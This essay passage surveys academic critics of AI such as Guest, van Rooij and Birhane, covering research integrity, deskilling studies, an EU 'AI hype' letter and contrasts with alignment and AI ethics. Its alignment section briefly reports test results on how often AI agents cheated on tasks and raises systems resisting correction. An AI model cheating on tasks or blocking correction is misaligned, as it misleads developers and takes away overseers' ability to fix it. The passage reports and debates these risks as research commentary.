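Downes, who also criticised the group's list of literacies, doubts that universities adopt anything uncritically and says no other technology has drawn as much criticism in Downes's years in the field. That may be true, but it doesn't help universities much if the critics are not the people who buy the software. Downes makes a better point about Guest and colleagues' claim that university values such as sustainability and openness "should naturally constrain AI use in academia". Downes thinks those values need defending in their own right, and that attacking AI instead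 helps people who oppose them. The word "naturally" is optimistic, because values don't constrain AI use until somebody turns them into rules.

Guest and colleagues attempt this with the five principles of the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity. The right-hand column below shows where a commercial chatbot might conflict with them.

| Principle | What it asks of researchers who use AI | Possible trouble with a commercial chatbot |
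|---|---|---|
| Honesty | disclose the use, and make no unfounded claims about what AI can do | none, if the user is honest |
| Scrupulousness | use only products with a well-specified function, validated for the scientific task | companies sell one product for almost every task |
| Transparency | use open-source, reproducible technology | the code is secret, and the model may change |
| Independence | keep AI companies' agendas out of the research, and declare conflicts | the supplier has an interest in some of the results |
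| Responsibility | avoid harm to people, animals and the environment, and obey the law | disputes over copyright, labour and energy |

A careful researcher can satisfy the first principle alone, but the others depend heavily on the company and its product. This dependence is the real point of disagreement with Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who writes the Replication Index blog. In *Against the “Against”*, Schimmack objects that the paper "collapses all AI use into 'uncritical adoption'". He says that critical use includes researchers questioning an AI system about statistical methods, students practising arguing with it or getting help with a difficult text before reading the original, and people who are not native speakers of English polishing their prose. Schimmack disclosed that he wrote the reply with ChatGPT.

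Strictly speaking, Guest and colleagues do separate acceptable from unacceptable use, since a technology could meet the five principles. But they distinguish between products, whereas Schimmack distinguishes between users. They did not adopt Schimmack's distinction when they revised their abstract for the 2026 version.

Each side is right about some cases. If a chatbot sorts interview answers into categories, its output becomes part of the evidence, so other researchers need to be able to repeat the step. A secret model that the company may replace next month is poorly suited to that. But when a chatbot polishes a sentence, readers can judge the result without knowing how it was produced. Psychologists also use closed statistical packages such as SPSS without anyone calling it a breach of integrity, though SPSS users at least know which test it runs and get the same answer a year later.

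Guest and van Rooij make a harsher claim in *Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Psychologists*, writing that "ultimately, contemporary AI is research misconduct". Schimmack quotes this statement in a second reply, *Is Using AI in Science Really “Research Misconduct”?* (2025). In the paper, Guest and van Rooij warn against replacing human participants with AI products and against outsourcing programming, writing and theorising to them. Their statement fails as a general verdict because misconduct is something a researcher does, such as inventing data or misrepresenting a method, and a person who openly uses a chatbot to check grammar has done neither.

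Other scholars start from similar principles and conclude that AI use should be allowed under certain conditions. The conditions in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include disclosing AI use, verifying the output and documenting synthetic data. Xie, speaking at an editors' panel reported in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), argued that journals can neither prevent nor reliably police AI use, and should judge the scholarship on its merits as long as the use is transparent and humans own the intellectual work.

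In the Leiden Madtrics blog post *Why AI transparency is not enough*, which lists the Guest paper as further reading, researchers criticise a standard checklist for disclosing which tasks an author gave to AI. They fear that ticking boxes will replace the harder job of explaining why anyone should trust a system that nobody outside the company can inspect. On Schimmack's point about language, they argue that the industry exploits researchers whose first language is not English, and that the remedy is to change how academia works. They may be right, but that remedy offers little to a researcher with a manuscript due in a few days.

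### Do students lose skills?

The letter states that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning and deskill critical thought". Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. In June 2025, "shown" was too strong for some of the sources on the senders' own reading list. One was Michael Gerlich's survey on AI tools and critical thinking, but a survey cannot establish whether AI weakens people's thinking or weaker thinkers rely more on AI. Another was Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", a classic 1983 account of how operators of automated plants lose the skills they need when the automation fails. Guest makes the same argument about students, but the analogy with plant operators does not show that AI affects students in the same way.

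The evidence has since improved. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised controlled trials with 1,222 participants. People who had received AI help did worse on their own afterwards and gave up more readily. Liu and colleagues contrast a good mentor, who holds back some answers to help the learner progress, with current AI systems, which give instant, complete answers and rarely refuse except for safety reasons.

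Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports a similar finding in chess. Students who could call up AI help whenever they liked missed out on the hard thinking that builds skill, and the gap in performance remained weeks after the training ended. Norderhaug's comparison with taking notes doesn't cover this kind of use, because a note-taker still has to decide what matters, while a chess student who clicks for help skips the thinking the exercise was meant to practice.

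The students told the researchers in interviews that too much help would hurt their learning, but they still clicked for help when a position got difficult. This fits Guest's insistence that students are not lazy and want to learn to think, and that many would favour a ban on ChatGPT and similar tools. Students who want to learn a skill may well welcome a rule that removes the temptation to use them.

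Still, these experiments covered only particular tasks and kinds of help. They provide decent support for keeping AI out of assignments meant for practice, but much less for the letter's sweeping sentence about "AI use" or Schimmack's equally sweeping assurance that questioning an AI system about statistics "doesn't deskill".

### A forecast in Brussels

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said in a budget speech that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that the Commission now expected it "already next year". Scientists asked her to withdraw the statement in a letter dated 10 November and published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatories.

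Birhane was one of them. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the Irish council, and Birhane use the phrase "we warn in the letter". On 11 November, Guest's group added an update about the letter to the page of its own open letter.

After a lengthy process, the signatories had learned from the Commission that the forecast rested on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces the opening of the letter, in which the signatories call these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They asked von der Leyen to retract the forecast, examine companies' claims about their products diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a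 Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

Shrishak and Birhane argue that such speculation costs taxpayers money. The Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on its own generative AI project, which runs on existing cloud contracts, and it paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, though data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. The larger figures don't measure the cost of hype very well, because governments and companies would need cloud services and data centres even without talk of superintelligence.

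CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports the signatories' view that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. The forecast has held up better than the demand to retract it. By the end of 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, so "approach human reasoning" was, if anything, modest for mathematics. A profit motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false, and Amodei and Altman could see how their companies' unreleased models were performing when outside scientists could not.

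The signatories had a stronger case about how the Commission had reached its view. The Commission regulates these companies and also buys from the industry, and it had taken a forecast about their products from their own chief executives. If the executives had been wrong, the Commission would have struggled to notice.

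## How do they differ from alignment researchers and from AI ethics?

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen wanted the Commission to stop planning around human-level AI, while many people who work on AI alignment want governments to begin preparing for it seriously. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. AI ethics is research and policy work on fairness, accountability, rights and harms, mostly in systems that companies and governments already use. Guest's group disagrees with alignment researchers about whether to expect human-level AI. It mostly agrees with people in AI ethics about the harms but sometimes disagrees with them about what to do.

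| Question | Guest's group | Alignment research | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | a relationship in which a technology seems to take over mental work | systems that act on goals, and may come to outdo people | many different products, some of which make decisions about people |
| Which harm matters most? | lost skills, hidden labour, corrupted scholarship | loss of human control over capable systems | discrimination, surveillance, exploitation |
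| Who should act? | universities, teachers, anyone offered the product | developers, and governments that oversee them | regulators, courts, auditors, companies |
| What is the remedy? | clear concepts, critical literacy, refusal | better training and testing, limits on development | audits, legal rights, liability |

The columns are a simplification, and some people belong in more than one. The reading list of *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* recommends a book by Ulises Mejías and Nick Couldry on big tech as a new colonialism. Couldry also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

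### Does a dangerous machine have to be human-like?

The case for alignment research begins with the fact that developers train machine learning systems to score well on something they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. This mismatch does little harm if a system only recommends films, but it can do more if the system writes and runs software for hours without supervision. If a system became capable enough to stop people from correcting it, developers might not get a second chance to fix the mismatch, so alignment researchers want reliable methods before anyone builds such a system.

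People with nothing to sell also take extreme AI risks seriously. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) lists mostly university affiliations for its authors, who include the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A profit motive does not explain this group's concern very well, though it may explain why chief executives talk about superintelligence.

Guest comes closest to addressing alignment in the 2025 paper on human-centred AI. Designers in that field often promise systems with "human-aligned values". Guest answers that a system has such values only where people actively uphold them. She argues that nothing formally guarantees these values and that people have to keep struggling over them. In a footnote she extends her criticism of correlationism to claims about safety. She also thinks every machine will always depend on people somewhere, and that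 only a person can decide to turn a computer off and on again. The danger she describes is "the domination of humans by other humans", partly through machines.

The remark about turning computers off is hasty. Many unattended computers have a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the machine when its program hangs, and nobody decides at that moment to restart it. Guest could fairly reply that somebody chose to install the timer, but alignment researchers worry about this gap between starting a system and controlling what it does later.

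The evidence for van Rooij and Birhane is more indirect. If the intractability theorem proved what van Rooij and colleagues think it does, alignment researchers would be preparing to control a machine that nobody can build. Shrishak and Birhane ask policymakers to stop using the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". They object, for example, to a Commission plan that expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. They are criticizing the industry's optimism there, and they mention neither alignment nor extinction. But they would probably also object to a safety law built around superintelligence, because it would use the same terms.

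Another hint is that the open letter's reading list includes a paper by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a set of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley that begins with transhumanism. Gebru and Torres connect the pursuit of AGI with eugenics and with promises of utopia. The list includes no alignment research to balance their paper, though a reading list is weak evidence of what its compilers think. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Even if it describes some believers accurately, the origins of a worry do not determine whether it is justified.

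None of the five collaborators is among the hundreds of signatories displayed with the *Statement on AI Risk*. A later text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 908 individual signatories, but its main page names only four, including Bengio and Steve Bannon. It is therefore unclear from that page whether any of the five signed.

Guest and her collaborators would agree with much of the declaration. The signatories want honest claims about what AI can do, no undue industry influence over regulation, and systems that do not make their users less capable. They want companies to test chatbots for harm to mental health before release, and they say AI should not supplant friendship. Guest similarly argues that a chatbot companion does little for a lonely person who knows that nobody is there, and that something worse has gone wrong if the person believes somebody is. In a supplement to the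 declaration, the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, warns against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. The group would object more to the demand to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, because that demand implies that engineers might be able to build it.

Alignment researchers answer the argument that AI systems are mere "decoys" for human cognition by saying that a machine must be capable to be dangerous but need not resemble a person. A digital clock, for example, can set off a bomb as punctually as a clockwork one. The decoy argument therefore does not weaken the alignment case. Only a limit on what AI systems can do would count against it, and their recent successes in mathematics make it hard to argue for such a limit.

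Tests also provide direct evidence of AI systems doing what their developers did not want. "Frontier Hazard Tracker" (December 2026), by the security startup Gray Swan, reported how often AI agents cheated on tasks in the company's own tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates do not depend on whether the models think as people do.

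Guest's warning about safety tests applies much more to the 0.8% rate than to the 62.8% rate. The model with the lower rate may behave differently in a twenty-sixth scenario, so the result doesn't establish that it is safe, whereas 62.8% is enough to establish that the other model cheats. Alignment researchers share Guest's worry, so she is closer to them on this point than her vocabulary suggests.

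Cheating on a task is much less serious than causing human extinction, and the published arguments for the extinction risk vary in quality. Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims without adequate support, according to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026). In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) describes people in the AI risk community as well-meaning but argues that belief in AGI is itself a danger. People who expect superintelligence in a few years may trust brittle systems today, and talk of scheming machines can hide the choices of the companies that built them.

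Salvaggio attributes many apparent improvements to better presentation, but that no longer plausibly explains systems that produce new proofs. The complaint that safety advocates avoid discussing corporate power was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The signatories of the 2026 declaration want criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

### Guest's quarrel with human-centred AI

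Human-centred AI is an attempt to design AI around people's needs. IBM describes it as building systems that amplify human abilities instead of displacing them, and Dutch universities in Eindhoven and Delft offer it as a specialisation. Guest objects that the label doesn't distinguish one kind of AI from another. On her definition, AI exists only where a technology takes on some of people's mental work, so all AI is centred on people. She thinks the technology's effect on those people is what matters.

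Guest finds four themes in the field and answers each:

- *Supporting human skills without displacing them or violating rights.* Researchers must recognise displacement when it happens, and act on it.
- *Giving systems human-aligned values, such as transparency.* People must uphold those values themselves.
- *Using human performance as a benchmark.* Researchers should reject benchmarks as meaningful.
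- *Studying AI systems with the methods of psychology.* This begs the question, because it assumes that a network has a psychology comparable to that of a living creature.

Her answer to the first theme is the most useful, because a promise to enhance people's skills means little if nobody checks whether they lose them. It also has a good historical example in the word "computer", which once meant a person, and in the twentieth century often a woman. Katherine Johnson calculated spacecraft trajectories at NASA, and when the agency moved to electronic computers, her colleagues asked her to check the machine's result. Electronic computers later took over such work, and historians left many of the women out of the record. Guest and two co-authors call this pattern Pygmalion displacement, in which machines displace women and people come to treat the machines as more human and the women as less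 so.

Guest and her collaborators add that the usual comparison of speed and accuracy overlooks a difference between the machines and the women they replaced, since a woman calculating the path of a shell could also question whether anyone should fire it. An alignment researcher might respond by training the machine to refuse. Guest would presumably say that such a refusal would be the decision of whoever trained the machine, and that the machine would still have replaced a person who could have objected.

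Guest's objection to psychological methods is weaker. A researcher can change one word in a question, ask it a thousand times and count how often the answer changes, without assuming anything about the model's mind. Her objection holds only when the researcher goes on to call the result a personality or a belief and treats that label as a finding.

### A term that Bender won't define

The group's closest allies in AI ethics are Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The open letter's reading list includes *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna's 2025 book against AI hype. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender argue that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the same priority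 more mildly, saying that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but that AGI gets too much attention while models already on the market need governing.

Bender and Guest agree that "AI" does not refer to one kind of machine. Guest defines the term so broadly that it covers an abacus, while Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declines to define it. Bender argues that the researchers who introduced the term chose it as a marketing device, to group unrelated problems under one label, appeal to funders and set themselves apart from the rival field of cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and supposedly recognise criminals from photographs, which makes it seem that one flexible thing does them all.

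Bender adds that they are separate, purpose-built systems. That is still true of face-matching software, but it poorly describes the general-purpose models that now translate, write code and prove theorems.

Bender also asks whether a system counts as AI when it does something that previously only people could do, or only when it can do everything people can do. Under Guest's definition, a system has only to do some part of a mental task. Bender's approach suits someone writing a rule, who can name dictation software or essay generators without using the term "AI". Guest's is better for a teacher who wants to know how a particular device affects a particular pupil.

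Guest and van Rooij also differ from Bender in being computationalists about the mind. Bender regards the comparison of the brain to a computer as a metaphor of its time, and notes that Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery and Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano. So Bender can reject claims of human-like AI without the intractability theorem, which assumes that a program for human behaviour exists. Bender draws on van Rooij and colleagues' criticism of makeism, but doubts that cognitive scientists can reclaim the word "AI" while companies use it to advertise machines as matching or exceeding people.

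### Auditing a system or refusing it

Birhane founded and leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and specialises in auditing AI models and training data, which means checking them systematically for specific faults. She has checked collections of images and text for hateful material, and tested how models classify people by race as those collections grow. Guest cites several of these audits in the same paper in which she rejects benchmarks. This is consistent if she means only that high scores prove nothing about human-likeness. If she rejects benchmarks altogether, she would also have to reject audits, including her own of the image-tagging services, because auditors also compare outputs with a standard.

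Auditing and refusing often support each other, since bad audit results are a good reason to refuse a product. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) treats refusal as one of several ways to challenge the idea that AI is inevitable, and calls for unity among people who use these approaches.

A successful audit can satisfy an AI ethics auditor without answering the objections of Guest and her collaborators. If an auditor finds that a program for predicting gender is more accurate for white faces than for Black ones, and the company fixes it, the auditor has succeeded. But Birhane and Guest objected to predicting gender at all, so they would still think nobody should build the improved program. Similarly, a chatbot can treat all students fairly and still write their essays for them. The letter's reading list includes an article by Pratyusha Kalluri, who advises readers to ask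 how AI shifts power instead of whether it is fair.

Refusal is also limited because it is available mainly to people who choose the software. A university can decline to buy a chatbot, but a tenant whose landlord screens applicants with an algorithm has little power to refuse it and may not know it exists. An audit, or a law that requires one, does more for the tenant. The group's emphasis on refusal makes sense for universities, which are both buyers and places of learning, but is harder to extend to people subject to software that others chose.

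### What can one bad answer prove?

Critics of AI like to show a chatbot saying something foolish. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, think the habit has damaged their own field. They fault critical scholars, themselves included, on three counts:

- Scholars treat a single output as a verdict on a whole system, although the same prompt can produce a different answer a minute later. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, and critics made much of it. Newer models draw the hands correctly, so those critics have lost their evidence.
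- Scholars call models black boxes and theorise from what goes in and comes out. This leads to folk theories, and it suits companies that want their products to seem mysterious and powerful.
- Scholars picture harm as the last step in a fixed chain from input to output, while companies keep changing the product and showing different versions to different users.

Offert and Dhaliwal want critics to sample many outputs and learn more from technical fields. They point out that Alan Turing's test was statistical from the start. Turing predicted that the average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, a prediction that takes many conversations to check.

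The first criticism applies to Birhane and Guest's experiment with pixelated photographs, which used one program and three pictures of one person. It does not apply to the group's formal arguments. The intractability theorem and the two clocks argument do not rely on chatbot output, so a better chatbot would not weaken them. The second criticism does not apply to Guest, who rejects the idea that a network's known mechanisms are somehow unknowable as "mysterianism". The third applies to Guest's claim that language models harm essay writers' skills no matter how the writers use them.

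Guest says one advantage of her definition is that scholars can analyse AI without referring to the latest advances. She compares automation to a road, which does not become something else by getting longer. Her argument therefore does not become outdated when image generators stop drawing extra fingers, but no new system can count as evidence against it either. Offert and Dhaliwal do not discuss this risk of formal arguments.

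Offert and Dhaliwal also ask whom critics hope to persuade by saying that technology is bad, since most scholars in the field already think so. That objection could be raised about the 2026 summer school, which required an interest in resisting AI hype. It applies much less to the group's papers for cognitive scientists, because many of their readers build neural network models and have strong reason to disagree.
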